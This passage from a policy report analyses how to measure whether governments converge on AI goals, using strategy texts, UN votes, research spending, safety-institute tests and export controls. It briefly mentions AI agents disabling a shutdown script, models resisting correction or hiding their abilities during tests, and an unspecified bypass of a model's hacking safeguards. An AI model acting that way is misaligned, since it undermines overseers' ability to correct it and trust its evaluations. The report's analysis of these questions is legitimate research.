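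The third measure, delta-convergence, is a fall in governments' distance from a chosen model, such as the best performer. The average distance falls from 2.5 to 1.25 if the model is a text that scores 8, but rises from 1.5 to 1.75 if the text scores 5, even though the four governments have moved closer to each other. The trend can therefore depend on whether the analyst chooses a European law or a Chinese framework as the model. For value-content goals, governments may not even agree on which end of the scale is better. Holzinger and Knill mention media regulation, where restricting harmful content competes with freedom of information.

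When the group is small, these results depend heavily on single documents. Suppose government B rose from 3 to 6 because its officials published strongly worded but non-binding guidance. A second coder who counts only binding texts would leave B at 3.

| | Start | Three years later | Three years later, B's guidance not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Government B | 3 | 6 | 3 |
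| Government C | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government D | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Standard deviation | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Change in gain per extra point at the start | | −0.6 | 0 |
| Average distance from a model at 8 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.0 |

With one text rescored, the spread is slightly wider than at the start and the laggards no longer catch up. Only the distance from the model still falls, because C and D moved towards it. One rescored text would hardly matter among 80 governments, but the dispute over guidance would keep recurring, so coders should publish the result under both rules.

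The standard deviation also treats every step on the scale as equal. Moving from silence to a passing mention could count as two points, the same as moving from a promise to a legal duty, though the first takes a government very little effort and the second may take years of parliamentary debate.

A figure for the whole group can also hide divergence between the governments that matter most. The standard deviation might fall because twenty countries became more alike, even as the United States and China moved apart. Holzinger and Knill therefore developed a measure that compares countries in pairs. It also works when the data record only whether a policy has some feature, which is how most studies of AI strategies code their texts.

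### Seventy-four strategies, coded for what they include

Faveri and Bhasin searched for strategies from 205 states, including some outside the UN. They accepted only documents that were strictly about AI and covered a whole country, which ruled out general digital plans and strategies for a single ministry. After dropping texts they could not obtain or that were not in English, they had 74 national strategies, plus regional ones from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

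They read the strategies once to list recurring goals, approaches and principles, and again to mark each item as present (1) or absent (0). For every 1, they copied the supporting passage into a spreadsheet. Spain's 2024 strategy, for example, got a 1 for supporting research partly because it mentioned training grants. Keeping the passages is good practice because it lets a critic dispute a particular entry without redoing the whole study.

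Support for national AI research appears in 71 of the 74 strategies and ethical use of AI in 68. Building national capacity appears in 61 and becoming an AI leader in 59. Human rights appear as a goal in only 23 and national security in 15, though governments may deal with security in separate documents.

The 59 are strategies, and an original and its update count separately, so the number of states is probably lower. The texts are similar, but their aims can conflict, because each additional government that wants first place adds a competitor. The count overstates this rivalry somewhat, because it includes strategies that aim to lead only a region. Kenya, for example, wants to be Africa's leading AI hub, and it could succeed without taking anything from Canada.

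Faveri and Bhasin describe the leadership goal as a case of strong convergence and national security as a case of divergence, but the strategies vary equally on both. Leadership is in 59 strategies and missing from 15, while national security is in 15 and missing from 59. Strategies are as similar on an item when they all omit it as when they all include it. For an item coded 1 or 0, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of strategies that include it. This is 0.40 for both leadership and national security, 0.20 for research, and 0.46 for human rights.

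Faveri and Bhasin are really tracking adoption, which can rise while governments grow less alike. If an item spreads from a tenth of strategies to half, its standard deviation rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and it falls only as the remaining half adopt it. If human control starts to appear in strategies, the early adopters would increase the standard deviation, and an analyst who looked only at that number might report divergence while the idea was becoming more common.

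Their evidence of change over time is weaker than their evidence of similarity. They mention the standard deviation as a measure but chart the number of strategies containing each item by year of publication. Eighteen of the strategies date from 2019 and three from 2017, so almost any item will seem to peak in 2019. They acknowledge this and explain that percentages would be no better, because in a year with three strategies an item could easily jump between 0 and 100 percent. Their finding that convergence accelerated after 2020 is therefore only suggestive.

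### From broad principles to particular requirements

Holzinger and Knill expect countries to converge most on having a policy at all and least on its exact settings. Any two governments that respond to a problem both have a policy on it, but they could set a standard or a tax at any number of levels. Holzinger and Knill were writing about environmental policy, but AI rules seem to follow the same pattern.

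Fritz and Giardini, who oversee the Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss-based record of digital regulation, compared 11 comprehensive AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph. They coded 70 regulatory requirements by which of the OECD's AI principles each one serves. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and 47 governments have endorsed its principles, which cover inclusivity, fairness, transparency, safety and accountability.

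China and the EU agree less when their requirements are compared in more detail. Over 30 percent of China's requirements concern fairness, compared with 15 percent of the EU's. More than 40 percent of the EU's requirements concern accountability. To ensure fairness, both require non-discrimination and data protection, but China also requires content moderation, and the EU also requires human oversight. Their rules on non-discrimination differ too. Chinese providers must prevent ethnically discriminatory output and price discrimination by recommendation algorithms, while the EU bans social scoring and requires developers of high-risk systems to guard against biased training data.

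These percentages are hard to use for judging alignment goals, because a single OECD principle can cover several goals. Content moderation in China largely serves a value-content goal, and human oversight in Europe is close to a control goal, but both count as fairness here. If China dropped its content rules and Europe its oversight rules, their fairness requirements might look more alike, but their aims would be no closer. An analyst would need to re-sort the 70 requirements by goal. The percentages also don't account for the weight of each requirement, since an outright ban and a duty to file a form each count as one. Fritz and Giardini compared the rulebooks at a single point, around 2024, so they measured how far apart the rulebooks were but not whether they were converging.

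Comparisons can also go beyond broad principles by checking whether a strategy provides any means of achieving its aims. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) plotted objectives against policy instruments in a matrix and analysed the links between them as a network. ("Alignment" in the title means the fit between a policy's ends and its means.) The more coherent strategies paired the aim of economic competitiveness with funding for innovation. Ethical aims often had no matching regulation.

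If this holds generally, the 68 strategies that endorse ethical AI are weaker evidence of what their governments will do than the 71 that support research. However, the paper gives its sample size only as "15-20" strategies, so readers can't work out how common the mismatch is. A strategy can also link an aim to an instrument, such as a research fund, that the finance ministry never pays for.

### Software that reads the texts

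Coding by hand is slow, and coders find only what is on their list. A topic model needs no list because it estimates the topics, and how much of each document they make up, from the word counts. It treats a topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. A structural topic model also uses facts about each document, such as its country and date, so researchers can test whether a topic takes up more space in Chinese texts than in American ones.

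*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes a topic-model comparison of Chinese, European and American AI policies that found significant differences in their priorities. This is useful evidence of what each government writes about, but a topic model doesn't record which position a text takes. A ministry that wanted people to approve every drone strike would use many of the same words as one that thought approval took too long. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), researchers increasingly combine topic models with manual reading.

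Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, used a different technique to find out what governments mean by "safety". They took official texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025 and recorded which terms occurred within 15 words of each other. They then scored how much more often each pair occurred together than expected by chance, with 1 as the maximum. In the European texts, the term most strongly associated with "safety" was "health", at 0.52. In the American texts it was "robustness", at 0.38, followed by "reliability". In the Chinese texts, the term most strongly associated with *anquan* ("safety" or "security") was "stability", at 0.24.

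Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. One regulates a product that needs a certificate, another an engineering system that needs to perform well, and the third a part of society that needs to stay orderly. They think this makes coordination very difficult, even for governments that sincerely want it.

The three results are not equally well supported. A 15-word window that moves along a text one word at a time covers each word 15 times. "Robustness" and "reliability" each fall in just 15 windows of the American texts, so each probably occurs once, in a passage that also mentions safety. By the same calculation, "stability" occurs about nine times in the Chinese texts and "health" at least 65 times in the European ones. The European result is therefore well supported and the Chinese one moderately so, but the American one could disappear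 if a single paragraph were left out.

They also go too far in rejecting the view that governments are competing over the same thing. The US and Chinese governments may mean different things by "safety", but they are arguing over the same advanced chips.

In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They grouped countries with similar profiles and found no American, European or Chinese bloc. The United States shares a group with Bangladesh and Brazil, China shares one with India and Japan, and Germany shares one with Saudi Arabia. The Chinese and Japanese strategies give similar weight to the economy and public services, but the two countries can still be rivals and want different futures for AI.

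The paper also shows how much the choice of a single document can matter. It represents the United States by its 2025 Action Plan. If it had used the legislative recommendations that the White House published in March 2026, which are shorter and have a narrower purpose, the country would have appeared elsewhere on the map, even though American policy may not have changed between the two.

### How similar texts can mislead

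Some phrases, such as "ethical AI", now appear in nearly every strategy because a strategy would look odd without them. Respect for human dignity and a commitment to diversity and inclusion each appear in fewer than 35 of Faveri and Bhasin's 74 strategies, so at least half of the governments that promised ethical AI did not mention dignity. A phrase that everybody uses doesn't distinguish governments, and counting it at full weight will make them look closer than they are. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving more weight to rare and specific commitments.

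Governments also copy text from other strategies. Faveri and Bhasin found that national strategies matched the regional one most closely in the African Union, and suggest that members with few AI specialists used the Union's strategy as a template. A government that copies a passage may agree with it or may have needed a strategy by a deadline, and the two cases look the same in the data. Counting both texts as independent evidence would exaggerate the agreement. Researchers can search for long runs of identical words and count the copies as a single source until the copying government has passed a law or spent money on the subject.

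Language affects the counts in two ways. Leaving out texts that aren't in English removes much of Latin America, since Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay all published theirs in Spanish. And because *anquan* means both safety and security, a Chinese text can mention it often without being especially concerned with either. Guo and Zhang's figures imply about 150 mentions of *anquan* in their Chinese texts and about 20 of "safety" in the much shorter American ones. China could seem interested in defence or worried about accidents, depending on whether a translator used "security" or "safety" every time.

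Strategies also go out of date while they remain in the dataset. Of the 74 strategies, 51 appeared before the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had only just come out. The governments that wrote them were thinking about medical diagnosis, factory robots and the training of engineers, and could hardly have had a view on AI agents that disable a shutdown script. Guo and Zhang's American texts include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Coders should therefore record whether each text is still in force, and compare governments only at dates when all of them had a text in force.

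Hardly anybody has counted alignment goals, which is the most serious limitation in using these studies to judge them. Faveri and Bhasin's list has items for safe and responsible AI and for safety and ethical risks, but none for keeping AI under human control or making it do what people intend. None of Antoine and Chalmers's eight themes is safety. The OECD principles include safety, but only as one broad heading. Models that resist correction could therefore be the main concern of one strategy and go unmentioned in another, and most of these studies would not show the difference.

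These studies provide evidence about strategic goals and, to some extent, about value content. They show that most governments want economic benefits from AI, that many want to lead, and that their rules diverge as they become more specific. They provide almost no evidence on whether governments agree about control. Measuring that would require coding each text for new features, such as whether it mentions loss of control, whether it requires developers to be able to interrupt a model, who may order an interruption, and whether anyone checks compliance.

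### Votes at the United Nations

Votes avoid some of these problems, because every government answers the same question on the same day and the answers don't need to be translated. Political scientists use votes in the UN General Assembly to estimate each state's ideal point, its preferred position on a line between two opposed tendencies in world politics. Their basic assumption is that a government votes for a resolution if the result would be closer to its ideal point than the alternative.

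Suppose the four invented governments have ideal points of 8, 3, 5 and 6, and a resolution appeals to everyone above 5.5. The governments at 8 and 6 vote yes and the other two vote no, which separates them into two camps but doesn't show how far apart the camps are. Two more resolutions, with dividing lines at 4 and 7, would put all four in the right order. In general, *n* votes along one line can sort governments into at most *n* + 1 groups. Real governments also vote for reasons unrelated to the resolution, such as pleasing an ally, so researchers estimate positions statistically from hundreds of votes. To measure convergence, they also need comparable resolutions from different dates.

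The Assembly has held far too few recorded votes on AI to estimate governments' ideal points with any confidence. In 2024 it adopted two prominent AI resolutions without a vote, an American proposal on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese proposal on helping poorer countries to build AI capacity. Resolutions that every government accepts don't help to separate their positions. The recorded votes have mostly concerned autonomous weapons and other military uses. They could help to compare governments on human control of weapons, but they don't cover civilian AI.

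Researchers have estimated governments' ideal points from their votes on every subject the UN General Assembly discusses. These scores mainly reflect long-running disputes over matters such as the Middle East, disarmament and human rights, so two governments with distant scores might both want AI systems that people can switch off, while two close allies might disagree about it. The scores are more useful for judging why governments agree. If governments with distant scores adopted the same detailed rules on human control, ordinary diplomatic loyalty would be a poor explanation.

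More votes on AI would help only if each vote covered one issue. A "no" to a text that combined human control with a new global body would be as hard to interpret as a missing signature on the Call for Control. UN members can ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph. A recorded vote on human control alone, repeated every few years, would measure convergence on that goal better than another count of national strategies.

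## Checking words against spending, testing and conduct

A government gives up very little by voting for human control of AI or signing a declaration about it, so a government that didn't care about the subject could do the same. An act is better evidence if an insincere government would lose more than it gained by doing it. Political scientists call such an act a costly signal.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

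In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two forms of costly signal. Leaders sink costs when they pay in advance, for example by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they ensure they will suffer later if they break their word, usually because people at home would punish them. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands.

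A sunk cost shows that a government is sincere only if it is more than an insincere government would pay. Suppose a government would gain £10 million worth of goodwill if others believed it cared about controlling AI. If it doesn't care, control research is worth nothing to it, so it would spend up to £10 million to look sincere. If it does care, it values each pound of research at 75 pence, so its net cost is only 25 pence in the pound and it would spend up to £40 million. Either kind of government might therefore spend £5 million, but only one that wants the research would spend £27 million.

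The spending wouldn't reveal why the government wants the research. A government that hoped to attract AI companies might also value the research at 75 pence in the pound, and would spend just as much. A costly signal shows that a government wants something it can get by spending money or effort, but that may not be its stated aim.

A public promise ties a government's hands only if an audience can recognise when it is broken and cares enough to punish the government. If a minister promises parliament a law on shutdown mechanisms by June, the opposition can attack her in July if it hasn't passed. Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, but other party officials might hold a public failure against them. A statute ties a government's hands more firmly, because courts can enforce it and repealing it takes time.

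Most joint declarations on AI demand little of governments up front and do little to bind them later. Signing takes a few officials some weeks of negotiation, and hardly any voters know what the text contains. Even those who do would struggle to identify a breach of the statement that AI "must remain" under human control. The promise of a public repository in the November Paris text comes closer to binding governments, because journalists can ask where the repository is.

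Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds instalment costs, which a government pays over time, and reducible costs, which it pays up front but partly recovers if it follows through. A safety institute's annual budget resembles an instalment cost. A government that trains inspectors before passing an inspection law pays a reducible cost, since the inspectors are useful only if the law passes. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal could improve credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

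### Money for alignment research

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. In February 2026, the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the total at £27 million and announced the first 60 grants, chosen from more than 800 applications. The institute defines alignment research as work on making AI do what people intend, without harmful side effects, while people can still oversee and control it. This is mainly a control goal, with some harm prevention, and it does not specify whose intent the AI should follow.

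One of the grants went to LawZero, a Canadian non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Its researchers train the checking component to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims. A government that only wanted to stop chatbots from giving offence would have little reason to fund this.

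Only part of the £27 million is British public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropic funders also support the project. Crediting the whole sum to governments would therefore exaggerate what they paid, and UK AISI's announcement gives a separate figure only for OpenAI. The foreign government partners are the Canadian and Australian safety institutes. Their participation is better evidence that Canada and Australia accept the project's definition of alignment than that they have given up anything for it.

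The project could also serve a strategic goal, since the UK government presented the grants as a way to cement Britain's position as a world leader in frontier AI research. If that were the main aim, most of the money should have gone to British laboratories. But the grants reached eight countries, and the three projects the institute described are led by LawZero and by researchers at Yale, MIT and Stanford. A government that pays foreigners to do research anyone can use probably wants the results, though it may also value the prestige.

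The project's future is less certain. In February the institute said applications for another round would open in the summer. By mid-August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* had closed applications and said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The first round still counts as a sunk cost, but Britain hasn't yet shown that it will keep paying.

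*USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an article on the Estonian technology site am.ee, reports that Britain's AI minister referred to a government investment of £1.1 billion in AI chips, about forty times the Alignment Project's total. Chips cost far more than hiring mathematicians, so the ratio doesn't measure how much Britain cares about its industry relative to control. A better comparison would be the share of each new AI budget that goes to alignment, year by year.

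Chinese spending is harder to count. The state backs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which builds models and studies their dangers, and universities do safety research with ordinary science grants. No official total for alignment research seems to be public. Anyone estimating one would have to decide whether to include work on keeping chatbots' answers consistent with the core socialist values, which many Chinese researchers could reasonably call alignment.

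Sorting the research by subject would help more than adding it all up. A filter for subversive text serves a value-content goal, while a method for catching models that hide their abilities during tests serves a control goal. The Shanghai laboratory's risk framework, written with the consultancy Concordia AI, covers loss of control as well as misuse. So at least some Chinese state-backed research fits the control goal, but China's spending on it can't be compared with Britain's.

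### What governments tell their institutes to test

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers told it to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's work on values. It kept working on how to control AI, though the new name could suggest otherwise, and launched the Alignment Project five months later.

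The change in the United States went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the centre to test for demonstrable dangers, such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons, to look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. This remit combines harm prevention with a strategic goal, with much less emphasis on control. In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

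Its technical work on preventing harm has continued under the new names. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre. The questions concern knowledge that can help make either useful or dangerous substances. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them and found that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve either purpose.

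But the centre is small and unsettled. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

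The budget probably understates what Washington spends on harm prevention. Trump's June order gave the classified hacking tests to security agencies, which don't publish what such work costs. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House also finished its voluntary testing framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the measures or the starting date.

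Officials may be keeping the framework secret so that hackers and companies can't prepare for the tests, but they may also be hiding how little it requires. Other governments' institutes have found a way to publish methods without revealing dangerous material. Canada's safety institute, for example, recommends that evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive test questions. The American government could do the same, so the need for secrecy is a poor reason to publish nothing.

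According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre's officials now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House will soften findings to please the industry, while others hope the connection will bring the centre more influence and money. If the centre starts publishing again, the test will be whether its reports include bad results for American models as well as Chinese ones.

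China has no single institute that does the same job. In February 2025 several existing bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents them in talks with foreign institutes. Its members include the Shanghai laboratory, Tsinghua University and a research academy under the industry ministry. They have considerable expertise, but each has its own work and funders, so a paper by one member is weaker evidence of what Beijing wants than a test that a ministry orders. The standards committee TC260, whose safety framework makes its goal of control clear, writes standards and guidance but isn't a testing laboratory.

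### What the international network has tested

Safety institutes formed an international network in November 2024. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that the members dropped "safety institutes" from the name and made Britain the coordinator after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

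The new name describes the network's work fairly well, since its joint tests have always been mainly about how to measure AI. In the pilot (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on school mathematics problems. Singapore measured 89.9 percent accuracy, while the Americans measured 96.4 percent. The testers shared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted answers differently. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2 percent.

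These differences would matter a great deal in a treaty. A rule covering every model that scored above 90 percent would have applied to this model in the United States but not in Singapore, even though both governments were acting in good faith. On a reading test, the American score was almost ten points higher than the British one, largely because the American team gave the model fuller instructions. The institutes found these differences using harmless questions, before any rule depended on the results.

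The members then ran tests in ten languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that automatic graders gave fairly similar results across languages, but expert reviewers found errors in several, especially those with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A government that relied on the automatic scores could have wrongly believed that its citizens were as well protected as English speakers.

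UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a third round of tests, on AI agents. The testers gave two models about 1,500 tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. The safer model passed about 57 percent of tasks in its best language and the other about 35 percent. Pass rates in earlier tests of conversation reached about 99 percent, but the comparison is rough because the tasks and models differed. Ratings by AI models differed from human reviewers' ratings in 23 to 28 percent of cases, usually because the AI ratings were too lenient.

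In the cybersecurity part, doubling the text an agent could process from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the virtual machines had a larger effect, appearing in 13 to 40 percent of failed tasks. The agents could still have solved these tasks another way, but the faults may have made them look less capable than they were. A government that wanted to exempt its companies' models could benefit from such faults without cheating.

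Together, the three exercises covered school mathematics, reading, privacy, crime, hacking, fraud and leaks. Most of these subjects fit the harm-prevention goal. None of the exercises tested whether a model would resist correction or shutdown, so they are weak evidence of a shared control goal. The loss-of-control tests that the signatories promised in Paris would therefore be new work for the network.

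The United States helped lead the pilot, contributed comments and analysis in the second round, and isn't among the participants named in the third. This could reflect a loss of interest or a shortage of staff. It is still in the network, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, from February 2026, says the American centre will advocate for US interests there. An institute can belong for that reason alone, so its part in the tests is better evidence of shared aims than its membership.

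The members completed their first joint guide to good practice in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guide helps independent evaluators choose tests, compare results and bring out a model's capabilities. The members plan to work on agents next. An institute that used the guide at home would give up some freedom to choose its own methods but save itself work, so even governments with quite different aims might adopt it.

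China has meanwhile built a larger and more political organisation. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) reports that 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in July. The organisation is based in Shanghai and aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Hosting it takes money and attention, so China's interest in shaping global rules is credible. It will be easier to judge whether China also wants to share safety work if the organisation runs tests and publishes results that embarrass a Chinese company.

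### The June suspension of two American models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

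The two products share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round the safeguards that limit help with hacking, and considered the problem narrow. The order worked against the government's promotion of American AI abroad, since it cut off an American company's customers three days after Fable's launch. Officials issued it anyway, which shows that they wanted something quite badly.

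If officials mainly wanted to prevent hacking, it is strange that they restricted only foreigners, because an American criminal could have used the same trick. A desire to keep the best models for Americans would explain the restriction better. But export-control law deals with foreigners' access to technology, so officials may have used nationality because it was the quickest legal tool. The wording of the order doesn't show which explanation is right.

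How the suspension ended is more helpful. The government restored foreigners' access on 30 June, after 18 days, which it had no reason to do if it wanted to keep the models for Americans. By then Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on security assessments. GovConWire reports that the company also set out criteria for judging a bypass's severity, including how easily people could discover it and turn it into a weapon, and invited outside researchers to report new bypasses. These terms all concern misuse, so the suspension was probably meant mainly to prevent harm.

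The government may also have had a strategic aim. According to Fortune (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. A model could meet that description by refusing to help hackers or by being useful mainly to Americans. If the government found a similar weakness in a model sold only inside the United States, its response would help show which he meant. Restricting that model too would suggest that the aim was to prevent harm, while leaving it alone would suggest a strategic aim.

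The suspension also affected other governments' aims. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the interruption had hit British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty. The American action was probably meant to prevent harm, but it gave an ally a reason to want its own models and chips.

### Restrictions on chips and materials

For several years, American rules have prevented Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips. They could apparently still rent the chips in other countries' data centres, and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how chip imports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew as a result. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap.

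Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers data centres that use the chips to train or supply models for such companies, according to the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Shipments to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, also need licences, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly.

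Under US export controls on advanced chips, American chip makers lose sales, data centres in friendly countries must investigate their customers, and the government risks a quarrel with all of them. It would be unlikely to accept these consequences if it didn't care who had advanced computing power. But it might care because it fears that a hostile state would use powerful AI to cause harm, or because it wants to stay ahead of China.

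The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what customers see. If Washington had wanted to hurt Chinese business in general, it would have had no reason to exempt them. The exemption fits both remaining explanations, since recommender systems don't help a country build weapons or win a race to the most capable models.

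Whether a customer needs a licence for the chips depends on where it or its parent company has its headquarters, not on how it tests its models. A careless American developer can therefore rent chips without the licence that a careful Chinese developer would need. This fits a strategic goal better than a general wish to prevent AI accidents. It could still fit harm prevention if officials think the danger comes from the Chinese state's intentions rather than from the model.

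How officials handle licence applications would help to show whether an export restriction is meant to prevent harm or to serve a strategic aim. If licences depended on safety tests or a proven civilian use, that would suggest harm prevention. If officials rejected nearly every Chinese application whatever the company offered, a strategic aim would be more likely. The government might also trade the rule for something else. Swanson (2025) describes such a case in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*. After trade talks with China, the Commerce Department suspended a rule that had extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. A government would be unlikely to bargain away a restriction if it thought nothing else was preventing a catastrophe.

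The US government was also divided over the rule. The Commerce Department announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), sees this wording as a sign of the split between agencies over whether to issue it. Jones Day dates the rule to 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. So Scott Bessent's Treasury was restricting China's computing power in the same week that he announced an agreement with China on human involvement in military decisions. The two are compatible, because the agreement concerns control of AI and the rule mainly concerns who leads in it.

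In October 2025, China announced strict export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and chip-making equipment. Uses in advanced chips and in AI with military potential would be reviewed case by case. The mention of military AI is consistent with trying to prevent harm. But weeks later, China suspended the controls until 10 November 2026 as part of a trade truce in which the United States suspended its ownership rule for the same period. The exchange suggests both restrictions were at least partly bargaining tools.

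Chinese regulators also told large companies in 2025 to stop buying certain Nvidia chips that were still legal to sell in China. This hurt the companies, because domestic chips were less capable and in short supply. Officials may have feared hidden backdoors, or wanted to create a market for Chinese chip makers. If backdoors were the main worry, officials should allow the chips after a thorough inspection. If they keep refusing chips that pass inspection but relax the restrictions whenever Chinese factories fall behind, support for Chinese chip makers is the better explanation.

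| Act | Goals it fits | What would help to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Alignment Project | Control, strategic | Whether later grants still go to foreign researchers |
| American chemistry tests | Harm prevention, strategic | Whether officials publish bad results for American models |
| June suspension of two models | Harm prevention, strategic | Whether a similar flaw leads to restrictions on American users |
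| Remote-access rule | Strategic, harm prevention | Whether licences depend on safety and use, or on trade talks |
| Chinese rare-earth controls | Strategic, harm prevention | Whether China relaxes them for civilian buyers or only in return for concessions |
| Chinese limits on buying Nvidia chips | Strategic, harm prevention | Whether chips that pass an inspection can enter |

### Do governments tell each other about incidents?

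A government can also give evidence of its sincerity by telling a rival about a failure by its own developers, because doing so embarrasses a national company and may reveal a weakness. The US-China incident channel announced in September would allow such disclosures, but neither government seems to have reported using it by the end of November.

The silence may mean that there was no incident both sides considered serious enough, that officials used the channel in secret, as they often do with military hotlines, or that they built it and ignored it. An outsider could look for indirect evidence that it was used. For example, if a Chinese agency warned banks about a malfunctioning American AI agent before its developer had disclosed the problem, the Americans might have passed on a warning. But the Chinese could also have detected the agent themselves, so a single case would prove little.

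Governments can share only what they know. In October the American task force on AI was still considering whether to make developers report incidents, so the US government may learn of some failures no earlier than the press does. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, but not every AI failure is a cybersecurity incident. An American reporting duty would be useful evidence even before anyone used the channel, because companies would bear its costs at once and the government would have information to share.

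## Testing whether models from different countries behave differently

If a government has got developers to build its goals into their products, those products should behave differently from products developed under a government with other goals. Anyone can check this by questioning published models, without relying on readouts, budgets, or the incident reports that governments can keep secret.

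The evidence is indirect, though, because a government can influence a model only through its developer, who may do less or more than the law requires. Training data also affect how a model answers. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found more than three million relevant Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3 to nearly 10 percent, although no American official had asked for this. The same model may also answer differently in Chinese and in English, and a business that builds a service on it can add its own instructions. A good test has to separate these influences from the government's.

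### Designing the test

The tester should compare models from several developers in each country, all released at about the same time, since rules and techniques change quickly. But models released at the same time can differ in ability. CAISI, the American testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. A second comparison can therefore match models by ability. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the Chinese model, released in June 2026, about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If a difference appears in both comparisons, neither age nor ability is likely to explain it.

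How testers access a model can also affect the results. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and warned that the developer's online service might give different results. Testing a downloaded copy shows what the developer trained into the model, while the online service may add filters. Many American models can't be downloaded, so the fairest comparison is usually between online services.

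Every model should get the same questions in every language. If the tester questioned Chinese models in Chinese and American models in English, they couldn't separate the effect of the country from the effect of the language. Political questions should come in versions that differ only in the country they concern, as in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. The test should also include harmless questions, to detect models that refuse many questions of every kind. The tester should ask each question many times, in a new conversation each time, because answers vary.

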